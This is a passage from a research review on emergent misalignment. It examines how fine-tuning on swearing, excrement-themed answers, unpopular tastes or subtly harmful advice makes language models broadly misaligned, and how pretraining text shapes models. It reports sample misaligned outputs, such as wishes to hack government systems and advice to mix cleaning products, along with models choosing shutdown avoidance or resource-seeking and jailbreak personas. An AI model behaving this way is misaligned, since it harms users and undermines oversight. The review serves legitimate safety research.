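About 2,000 answers remained. Megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama on them and a control copy on the original polite answers, then gave both copies the open questions from the insecure-code experiment. A grading model scored the replies, and megasilverfist read the 75 rated most misaligned. Ten were clearly malicious, and two were selfish but not malicious. The control model gave no malicious answers. The fine-tuned model's overall misalignment rate is presumably much lower than ten in 75, because these were the replies with the worst scores.

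When a user offered to grant the model one wish, one response was a request for help tracking down a woman who had left, including where she now lived. Another was a request for the complete FBI file on the rock band The Doors. The grader gave both responses 0 out of 100. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage, and justified them by citing their benefits.

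Megasilverfist concluded that all of the answers were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot". Even the malicious ones resembled an unpleasant real person more than the comic villain that fine-tuning on insecure code tends to produce. This fits persona inference, and so does the model's reply to a bored user. The training data had been screened for hostility towards the reader, but the model told the user, in obscene terms, not to be a coward about explaining the problem. It seems to have learned to insult people from swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, which makes sense if it inferred a kind of speaker. However, the screening was imperfect, and a few insults may have got through.

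A shallower explanation is that fine-tuning might only have made swear words more likely, and once an answer contains one, the model may continue it the way such texts usually continue. Megasilverfist proposed to test this by having the original model complete answers from the first swear word onwards. If it produced the same nastiness, the training would have changed little besides the model's vocabulary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account more generally. In 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they found that test questions closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation drew more evil answers (an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and evilness).

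The experiment offers mixed evidence for the claim about subtle endorsement. Crude wording alone made the model coarse and occasionally nasty, a milder change than polite bad advice caused in GPT-4o. But the two cases involve different models and differ in whether the content was harmful, so comparing them reveals little about tone. The coarse manner also spread from encyclopedia topics to boredom and wishes, which counts against the premise that what a model learns from abusive text stays limited to similar contexts. This isn't a fair test of the premise either, because every training answer contained swearing and the model had no polite examples from which to learn when not to swear.

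The evidence has other weaknesses. The only review of the 75 judgements was a spot check of ten by the author's relatives. In a discussion of later work with the same models, a commenter objected that differences between single training runs can be noise, and megasilverfist, who was paying for the research personally, had little computing power to repeat runs. The model may also be too small. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, although Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size among their eight models.

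### Graders that penalise swearing

The experiment's most useful result is that, in a first sample of 200 replies, the usual grading procedure gave very low marks to answers that megasilverfist considered harmless. One reply to the bored user, which scored 10 out of 100, was a foul-mouthed but enthusiastic description of the Svalbard seed vault, an Arctic store of the world's crop seeds.

Megasilverfist then switched to another grading model and told it to judge content rather than tone and not to count profanity as misalignment. In a check on 500 answers from the training material, this reduced the bias but did not remove it. The new grader did better on answers that differed from polite ones only in their swear words than on answers that were gruff or cheeky throughout. Of the 75 replies it rated worst, Megasilverfist counted 63 as neither malicious nor selfish.

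This matters for any comparison between calm and abusive training text, because a model trained on abusive text may swear in its test answers. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of those that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose two models each give 20 harmful answers in 100, but one was trained on calm text and the other on abusive text. With invented but plausible error rates, the results could look like this.

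| | Calm training text | Abusive training text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| Harmless answers flagged | 1.6 (2%) | 12 (15%) |
| Measured misalignment rate | 17.6% | 30% |

The models are equally harmful, but the abusive text looks nearly twice as damaging. The bias therefore makes an experiment less likely to find that subtle endorsement has the stronger effect. If an experiment with such a grader still found that calm text did more damage, the bias couldn't explain the result, but it could explain the opposite finding, so people would need to check the answers before relying on it. OpenAI's comparison of subtly and obviously wrong advice mostly avoids this problem because both sets of training answers were polite.

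Most of the distortion in the table comes from harmless answers that the grader flags. There is some evidence that a grader might also overlook harm in polite answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 grading models pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond, before answering in full. Nine of the 11 graders tended to rate the apologetic version safer. GPT-4o, which graded the insecure-code experiment, favoured it by 83 percentage points, while Command R favoured the plain version by 49 points. When the graders compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use, adding the apology to one model's answers shifted the results by at most 15 points.

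However, an apology of this kind resembles a refusal, and graders may be reacting to that rather than to politeness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a friendly closing offer of further help, which made little difference to most graders. In a related test in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a model rewrote answers as lists, news reports or stories. People judged the rewritten answers almost exactly as they had judged the originals. Rewriting answers as stories made the safety graders less accurate, but the formal tone of a news report had no consistent effect. The evidence that graders penalise swearing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reward a calm manner. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that most newer graders, including strong ones, were still swayed by many of the 12 kinds of superficial feature it tested.

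If researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, they could estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for coarse and polite answers and correct the measured rates:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

In the table, this gives 20% for both models. Domingues and colleagues also reduce the problem by scoring abusive content separately, since a model that only swears should do badly mainly on that score. But they still rely on grading models, which they warn can misread intent and miss subtle cases, and only one person checked the grades.

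### Scatological answers and unpopular tastes

Besides swearing, other harmless or merely odd training data can also shift a model. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 answers that were correct but always involved excrement. For example, the assistant answers "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement, and tells a farmer who wants a better crop to spread manure. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, and a second copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. Most of the answers are politely worded and odd only in their subject.

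Bostock asked the model each of the eight standard questions 200 times and used GPT-4.1 mini to grade the answers. Harmful answers were rare but much more common than from the original model. Some expressed a wish to hack into government systems or told the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented that even benign fine-tuning can make 1 to 2% of answers to these questions misaligned. Bostock then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the scatological model.

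The control wasn't an equal match, because the scatological answers were harder for the model to predict. At the start of training, its average prediction error was about 6 nats per token on the scatological answers (equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.25%) and about 3 on the ordinary answers (about 5%). Both errors fell to about 1, so the scatological training had to change the model more. That larger change could itself contribute to misalignment, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learn the narrow task first and become misaligned only with further training.

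Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though. One reader rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, changing a farmer spreading manure, for example, into consciousness fertilising itself. The model's initial error on these answers was even higher, about 7 nats, but training on them led to less misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the model learned in pretraining that chat assistants don't normally talk about excrement, so it treats the answers as coming from some other speaker. The closest match would be the "evil" version of a chatbot that people coax out of these systems and post online.

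Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found a larger effect with training data that was neither harmful nor crude. He noticed that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating on tasks tended to express preferences for unpopular music, art and atmospheres. He then trained ordinary GPT-4.1 on such preferences alone. In each example, a user asked an open question about taste and the assistant named something that most people dislike. On average, 15.9% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. That is roughly a third of the rate that insecure code caused in GPT-4.1, though the two averages may not cover the same questions.

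A control model trained on equally emphatic but popular preferences gave notably fewer misaligned answers, so having opinions wasn't the cause. Woodruff also varied how strongly the assistant stated each preference and how fully it explained it. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and at length, which makes it less likely that the model was only picking up a provocative tone. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A commenter asked whether the test was detecting evil answers or just unpopular ones, since a model that has learned to say what most people dislike will also give some unpleasant opinions. That could inflate the rate of misaligned answers on questions about gender roles or dinner guests, but it less naturally explains dangerous practical advice.

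Fine-tuning on text about dog poo or a taste for bad music also makes models misaligned, so the broad misalignment caused by polite, inconspicuous bad advice is very weak evidence that subtle harm is especially damaging. Bostock made a similar point about the whole field, arguing that once excrement produces the phenomenon, finding it in another dataset is no longer interesting. For the claim to hold, subtle endorsement would have to do more damage than both abusive text and text that is equally odd but harmless. If the effect depends on how far a text departs from an assistant's normal answers, abusive text should do more damage, because a rant is much further from those answers than a courteous column about protection plans.

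### Crude wording combined with harm

None of these experiments includes abusive text that endorses harm. Megasilverfist deliberately screened it out, along with insults and contempt for groups of people. Obscenity was the only explicit toxicity left in the data. The remaining text is closer to the example of the nurse who swears while giving good medical advice than to that of the man who wants to cheat pensioners.

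The effect of the missing combination doesn't follow from the effects of its parts. Let $M$ be the misalignment rate after training on a given kind of text. The difference that crude wording makes to harmful text, minus the difference it makes to harmless text, is

$$I = (M_{\text{crude, harmful}} - M_{\text{calm, harmful}}) - (M_{\text{crude, harmless}} - M_{\text{calm, harmless}}).$$

The per-document claim requires the first bracket to be negative. The profanity experiment tests only the second, which seems to be slightly positive, since the swearing model gave some malicious answers and the control gave none. If crude wording had the same effect whatever the content, $I$ would be zero and abusive endorsements would do slightly more damage than calm ones. For the claim to be true, swearing must reduce the effect of the harmful content by more than the harm it adds on its own. A hostile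 setting that explains the harm away could cause such a reduction, but open contempt for the victims could raise $I$ instead.

Megasilverfist's method could supply the matched texts needed to measure the first bracket. A model would rewrite polite bad advice to include frequent swearing, and researchers would check that each answer was still equally harmful. The rewriting is probably the hardest part, because commercial models tend to avoid swearing and may soften the bad advice or add malice that the original lacked.

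## Whether the results carry over from chat answers to web documents

Almost all the evidence from fine-tuning concerns chat answers. A language model wrote most of them on request, and researchers then trained a finished assistant to give them. The column about protection plans, by contrast, doesn't answer anyone's question, its author isn't an assistant, and it would be one of billions of documents in a model's pretraining data. The claim's fourth premise, that results from narrow fine-tuning carry over to pretraining, has to hold despite these differences.

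In fine-tuning, every bad answer comes from the same speaker that researchers question afterwards. Web text has millions of authors, so a model can learn that some of them cheat pensioners without learning anything about the character it will play later.

Harmful text is also more concentrated in fine-tuning sets than in pretraining data. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 answers, at perhaps 200 tokens each, has 1.2 million tokens, and often all the answers are bad. Minder and colleagues' classifier marked 27.5 billion tokens of their pretraining collection as harmful, but that was only 5.5% of the collection. Diluting the bad answers matters in fine-tuning too, as OpenAI's researchers found when they mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct advice.

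Finally, fine-tuning starts from a model that already has an assistant's character and usually some safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new material. A model in pretraining has no safety training to forget, so this part of the effect would not occur there. Forgetting how to refuse can't explain the whole effect, because the version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, although that version had also already been trained as an assistant.

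### Tracing characters back to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by a group at the University of Bonn, is the most direct attempt to connect chat answers with web documents. The researchers first fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on bad medical, legal and security advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the advice, and a filter removed anything overtly harmful to keep the harm subtle. After this training, 17 to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned.

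They then looked for internal features that had become more active, much as OpenAI's researchers had done with GPT-4o. They found features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreak" prompts, in which a user tells a chatbot to play an uncensored or evil character. Inconspicuous bad advice had again strengthened openly nasty characters. The researchers also added candidate features one at a time to well-behaved models, and about a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned.

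One result concerns manner. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment rate after training on bad medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%. In that model, a polite and hesitant manner apparently goes with good behaviour. This fits the second premise's assumption that models connect manner with character. It is awkward for the claim itself, though, because it makes a rude author a more natural source of bad behaviour than a polite one. (A language model supplied the feature's label, which may be loose.)

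The Bonn researchers examined what kind of text the harmful features correspond to, using one million web documents from an open pretraining collection, spread equally over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity across each one. The top documents for some features were about villains, or about domination and coercion, and included fan pages on fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and vigilante reports that presented harm as self-defence. Other features had no particular subject. The sarcasm features responded to irony, mockery and cynical criticism in almost any genre, and sometimes no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top thousand documents. Blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions were especially common.

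These documents don't fit easily into the contrast between calm endorsement and explicit toxicity. A victim's account of abuse depicts harm rather than endorsing it, and mockery is neither calm nor necessarily obscene. A filter that looks for slurs would presumably miss much of this text, which is consistent with the fifth premise. But the results don't single out writing like the reasonable-sounding columnist's.

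The researchers also warn that the link is correlational, as it was for GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. The developers haven't published the models' pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether it included these documents. Training a model on the top thousand documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but this only shows that the documents push a finished model towards a feature it already has. Showing that the documents created the feature would require adding or removing them in pretraining, which was beyond the group's budget.

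### Training on the documents themselves

The Bonn researchers then tested whether training a model on such documents makes it misaligned. For each of three features, they took the top 50,000 documents and had a language model score them for quality and for how far they conveyed, advocated or even subtly normalised harm without condemning it. A language model also wrote a user question to fit each document, and the researchers kept the 1,000 best question-document pairs.

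They made two versions of these pairs. In one, GPT-4o mini removed web page clutter such as share buttons but kept the content, tone and meaning. In the other, it wrote a new question and answer in the same tone, using the document only as a starting point. For comparison, they ran both kinds of training with random web documents. The table gives the highest misalignment rate in any run, followed in brackets by that run's share of incoherent answers.

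| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected web documents, lightly edited | 3.33% (40.42%) | 4.58% (32.08%) |
| Random web documents | 3.75% (66.25%) | 1.67% (37.08%) |
| Synthetic answers, seeded from selected documents | 7.08% (6.67%) | 10.42% (9.58%) |
| Synthetic answers, seeded from random documents | 3.75% (9.17%) | 3.96% (8.75%) |

The human-written documents mostly just made the models incoherent. The synthetic answers caused more misalignment while leaving the models largely coherent, and Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time after training on the answers made for Gemma 3. The subject of the seeds also mattered. In matched runs, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with selected seeds as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The true uncertainty is larger than this interval because each rate comes from one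 training run and eight test questions.

The table slightly understates how much misalignment the human-written documents caused, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers alone, the 4.58% becomes about 6.7%. On this measure, the comparison with random documents is inconsistent between models. At the same settings, random documents led to 2.7% in Gemma 3, well below the selected ones, but in Gemma 2 they led to 11.1%, compared with 8.6% for the selected ones. A model that gives mostly incoherent answers apparently also gives some misaligned ones, whatever the subject of its training text.

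It isn't clear why the synthetic answers worked better. The chat format alone can't explain it, because the edited documents also followed a user's question. But those documents probably still read like blog posts, whereas the synthetic answers addressed the question directly. Model-written phrasing may also be easier for another model to learn without losing coherence. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more, and suggest testing human-written answers in chat form.

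Another reason could be stance, or whether a text endorses the harm it depicts. The scoring instructions include an example passage in which a man tells a woman she is crazy for thinking he is controlling, and she starts a journal to remember what really happened. The passage has a harm score of 6 out of 10, although it depicts abuse and arguably takes the woman's side. If many of the selected documents were like this, the edited versions depicted harm, while synthetic answers in an adviser's voice may have endorsed it.

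The Bonn researchers suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant role, rather than creating a new one. If so, a short, harmful answer points the model to a character it already has, and a long web page in somebody else's voice does this poorly. Fine-tuning experiments would then measure how well a text points to a bad character, while the claim about web text also concerns how such characters form and how readily the assistant comes to resemble them. For example, a courteous harmful answer might point very effectively to a character that the model learned about from rants.

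The low rates for human-written documents therefore don't show that such documents are harmless in pretraining. Training a chat model on web pages disrupts its learned tendency to answer questions, which a model in pretraining doesn't have.

### Human mistakes and light rewrites

OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem with human-written data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training GPT-4o on real human mistakes caused almost no misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent, and the flaws in the data seem to have hardly mattered. Models trained on the flawed datasets did only slightly and inconsistently worse than models trained on sound counterparts. Incoherence and misalignment rose together, sometimes within five to ten training steps. One model trained on harmless Python functions gave an answer that counted as misaligned, advising someone with a trespassing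 neighbour to pee on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite four of the datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were barely noticeable, but training on the rewritten text led to less incoherence and misalignment than training on the originals. The researchers suspect that training on human text disrupts GPT-4o because the text differs too much from what the model would write.

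This seems to contradict the Bonn experiment, in which model-written text did more damage than human text, but OpenAI's human data contained mistakes, whereas the Bonn group had selected its documents for harm. Model-written phrasing may mainly keep a model coherent enough for its answers to show what the content taught it. OpenAI's researchers don't rule out that clearly malicious human text would cause emergent misalignment. Human-written Reddit replies did teach a model abuse in Wichers and colleagues' experiment, but that model had only been through pretraining and was tested on the same kind of forum post.

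GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under instructions to be wrong, so a model trained on them might copy the character those instructions created as well as the errors. To avoid this, OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini for its own inaccurate answers, with no text to imitate, and it also became broadly misaligned. The effect therefore doesn't depend on hidden traces of an instruction in the training text. But learning from rewards resembles pretraining on web pages even less than learning from example answers does.

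Safety training affects the result too. After fine-tuning on harmless human data, the version of GPT-4o without refusal training gave misaligned answers up to three times as often as before. Most of these answers were still in the few narrow areas where it had given misaligned answers originally.

### The form and purpose of a text

The form of the training data matters even within chat. Li and colleagues rewrote advice and opinions as small computer functions with the same content. For example, an assistant's statement that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returns them as its favourite music. They also did the reverse, turning insecure code into advice. The code format was less harmful, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Changing a chat answer to a magazine column could easily matter as much.

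The format also seems to change what the model learns. Li and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its activations associated with its misalignment. The misalignment rate fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to a general evil persona. In support, they compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models, but in only some of the instructed ones. These results are consistent with several harmful personas, each tied to a kind of text. If that is right, we can't assume that a finding about advice also holds for essays or comment threads.

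A chat question can resemble the training data in its subject or in what it asks the model to do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tests the two separately. Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets by crossing three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the bad answers in each dataset and tested each copy on all 12. Misalignment spread readily to other domains, but less so to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would also tutor badly in finance. Advice and tutoring transferred strongly to each other, possibly because both can tell a user directly what to do.

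If this also holds for web documents, harmful text should affect an assistant most when it resembles the responses users ask the assistant for. The column about protection plans gives advice, which users often ask for, but few users ask for a comment that only insults another commenter. Calm endorsement on the web probably matches an assistant's tasks more often than abuse does, which would support the claim about the whole corpus. It doesn't support the per-document reading, because the rant about protection plans gives advice too, and a difference in task can't explain a difference in effect between calm and abusive texts that give the same advice.

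Askin and colleagues also ran a small pretraining experiment in an artificial language. Each task had two possible answers, one arbitrarily labelled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained small models on different mixtures of the two, trained them to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misaligned answers to other domains after fine-tuning rose from about 7 to 15 percentage points for the hardest task, but stayed between 15 and 18 for the easiest.

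Bad text in pretraining could therefore leave a weakness that appears only after further training. But Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2 to 4% of web text promotes harm, and the lowest share in this experiment is many times that. The answers also had no meaning or tone, so the experiment offers no evidence on which kind of harmful text would leave the greater weakness.

### Whether the test measures misalignment

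A prior question is how solid the results are. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on human-like failures in AI, including emergent misalignment, needs stronger evidence for its conclusions. Many studies use about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. The usual instructions to the grading model contain the phrase "I am worried it might be harmful", which may bias the model. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different graders and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

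They also repeated the experiments on unpopular tastes and scatological answers with Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these harmless datasets led to misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52%. A low rate after training on harmful text may therefore be due only to the text being unusual. The 4.58% for human-written documents in the Bonn experiment falls between those two rates, though it comes from a different model.

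The difference between 4.58% and 10.42% would also fit within the range that Gupta and colleagues obtained from a single set of answers. But the same grader scored both sets with the same cut-offs, and a harsher grader would probably have raised both rates, so the comparison is safer than that range suggests. Comparing rates from different papers is much riskier, and a difference of a few percentage points between one group's calm text and another group's abusive text would mean very little.

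More recent experiments answer some of the criticism. Li and colleagues used 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and Askin and colleagues used 240 broad prompts as well as 400 for each of their 12 datasets. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* cites a check in which the standard grader agreed with two human annotators 91% and 93% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned. In Li and colleagues' own check, however, the rank correlation between their grader and human scores on 200 answers was only 0.60. The Bonn group's controls are perhaps the best reply, because they show a difference too large to be an accident of grading. Models fine-tuned on good advice gave at most 0.42% misaligned answers, compared with at least 17% after bad advice in the same fields.

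Smaller differences remain doubtful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but the apparent recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. This makes it more important to match calm and abusive text in length when comparing them. Paulo and colleagues found that length hardly predicted an example's influence within one dataset, but a difference in length between datasets may still matter.

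Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does from evidence of why it does it. The claim about subtle endorsement requires the second kind, because it is about a cause in the training text. They accept that weaker evidence can justify precautions, so a developer might reasonably screen pretraining data for calm endorsements of harm before anyone has shown that these do more damage than abuse.

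### How much of the analogy holds

The analogy between chat answers and web documents is strongest for the general idea that harmful text can affect a model's behaviour on subjects far from the text's own. The model has features for bad characters before the harmful fine-tuning begins, ordinary web pages activate them, and answers seeded from those pages do more damage than answers seeded from random pages. It is reasonable to infer that pretraining text contributes to these characters, though the Bonn experiment can't show which documents do.

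The analogy is much weaker for predicting how large the effects will be and which kind of text will have the larger one. In fine-tuning, the size of the effect depends on the format, the task and who wrote the text, and web documents differ from chat answers in all three. OpenAI found a slightly larger effect from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice, but that gap is smaller than the effects of these differences, so it gives almost no reason to expect the same order in pretraining.

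The profane answers in megasilverfist's experiment were also written by a language model, as chat replies in the voice of a single assistant, so their fairly mild effect doesn't show that a hostile forum would have a mild effect in pretraining.

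## What pretraining experiments with toxic and harmful text found

A few groups have changed the pretraining text itself, so their results don't depend on the analogy with fine-tuning. Kenneth Li and three co-authors did this for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, training one-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text plus posts from 4chan's hostile "politically incorrect" board. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. The ordinary text came from C4, a web collection whose makers had already filtered out most toxic pages.

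The board's posts use coarser language than the pages in C4, and presumably also approve of worse things and do so more often. Adding them therefore changes register, severity and stance together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the slurs from the effect of the opinions.

### Adding 4chan

Li's group had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups of people, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The group then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one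 trained on 10% 4chan posts.

| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

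The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model on both sets of prompts before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. The benefit was largest when 4chan made up about 10 to 15% of the training data, and shrank beyond that. It also depended on the treatment, and fine-tuning on example answers alone left the two models with nearly equal toxicity scores (39.3 and 37.6 on Toxigen).

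The bottom row overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also did more damage to that model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering, with an error of 2.85, to the other model under strong steering, with an error of 2.88. The 4chan model then does much better on Toxigen (8.2 versus 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

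Li's group explains the advantage by how models represent concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts must share directions in its activations. The group defines the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction completely. The group trained a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the group added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, steering a model that learned it from very few examples will also disturb unrelated concepts.

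The evidence from the larger models fits this, though the measured difference is small. Probes that read toxicity from individual parts of the network were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. However, toxicity became particularly easy to read from a few parts, and steering uses only the best 30.

These results support the view that overt toxicity does limited lasting damage, because treatment could more than undo the effect of billions of tokens of abuse. But Perspective scored the continuations, so the results measure how abusive the model's language was. A model could stop using slurs and still have picked up the board's opinions about the people insulted there.

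The closest thing to a test of behaviour was an attack that searches for text that will make the model comply when added to a harmful request. It succeeded on 80% of requests for the model pretrained without 4chan data and 82% for the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data. Under strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 requests, either difference could be due to chance.

The experiment provides no evidence about calm endorsement of harm, because no model was trained on extra text of this kind. C4 probably contains some, but the amount was the same for every model. The effect of adding more is unclear. The column about protection plans has nearly everything in common with good retail advice, so a model may have no separate direction for what is wrong with it, and steering might damage the good advice too. But Li's explanation implies that more examples of calm endorsement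 would help a model represent it separately, as more abusive text did for toxicity. The group suggests testing whether its results extend to other properties relevant to alignment.

Li's group also compared its method with an older one that puts a label, such as "This is a toxic post", before each pretraining text according to the text's Perspective score. At test time, the prompt contains the non-toxic label. This lowered the Toxigen score to 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score at 30.1, about the same as without labels. So an explicit label in pretraining can work as a cue that confines what a model learns from abusive text to abusive contexts, but not reliably. The labels described only toxicity, so this doesn't show whether a cue works better for abuse than for polite bad advice.

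### Calm descriptions of AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues added calm text to the training data to test self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that descriptions of misaligned AI in that data make the resulting models less aligned. Their four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, differed only in what they had learned about AI.

1. One learned from ordinary web text.
2. One learned from the same collection after word lists had removed most pages about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. Repeated pages filled the gap.
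3. One had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems do something misaligned.
4. One had as many synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

The synthetic documents ranged from research papers to stories, and also gave the AI system's reasons for not taking the alternative. Tice and colleagues then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in invented situations, such as designing its own successor. Each question offered two actions, an aligned one and one that would help the system gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

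| Pretraining text | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | Above 9% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The difference between the first two rows is the best evidence from pretraining that non-abusive text can shift a model's dispositions. Web pages about AI are mostly news, technical writing and fiction, and a toxicity filter would presumably keep nearly all of them. Removing these pages reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points.

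However, writers of such pages may not approve of the behavior they describe. Web text about AI includes work by researchers who study how AI systems might deceive people because they want to prevent it. If those pages contribute to the effect, a writer's stance matters less than the claim about subtle endorsement implies. Tice and colleagues also point out that the model trained without text about AI may have chosen differently because it lacked knowledge. Its training data included few examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations, so the case for resisting shutdown may have been too unfamiliar to affect its choice.

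Adding documents that described good AI behaviour reduced misaligned choices by 36 points on the questions they covered, while adding documents that described bad behaviour raised them by only six points on the covered questions and not at all on the others. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains so many descriptions of misaligned AI that another 1% has little effect. If the same is true of polite dishonesty, removing one calm endorsement would also have little effect, because many others would remain.

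A commenter on Tice and colleagues' LessWrong post guessed that much of the effect comes from the synthetic documents' resemblance to the test questions. The results on questions the documents didn't cover are some evidence against this, since the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI improved by 34 points there. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety, so they pose similar dilemmas. The results don't show that an assistant trained on these documents would also treat a shopkeeper's customers better.

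The result that fits the claim least well is that the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li's explanation may apply: bad behaviour is easier to train away if the model has already learned to represent it well. The documents were calm in tone, unlike 4chan posts. If the explanation is right, overt toxicity isn't the only kind of harmful text whose effects are easy to train away.

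The effect of a document may also depend on when it appears in training. When Tice and colleagues added the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training. Late documents also had more effect on the models before post-training, although there were only about a tenth as many of them. A fair comparison of calm and abusive texts would therefore have to place both at the same points in training.

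Tice and colleagues didn't train a model on abusive text about AI. They could have isolated the effect of register by comparing the third model with one trained on descriptions of the same misaligned systems in the language of a hostile forum. Without that comparison, their experiment shows that calm description can shift dispositions, but not that it does so more than abuse. They also trained each model only once because of the cost, so the six-point increase could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

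They also report that adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining did not protect models against emergent misalignment. If pretraining and fine-tuning both simply changed how likely the assistant was to be a good character, models pretrained on this text should have been harder to corrupt. This is another reason to be cautious about applying fine-tuning results to pretraining.

### Removing harmful documents or commenting on them

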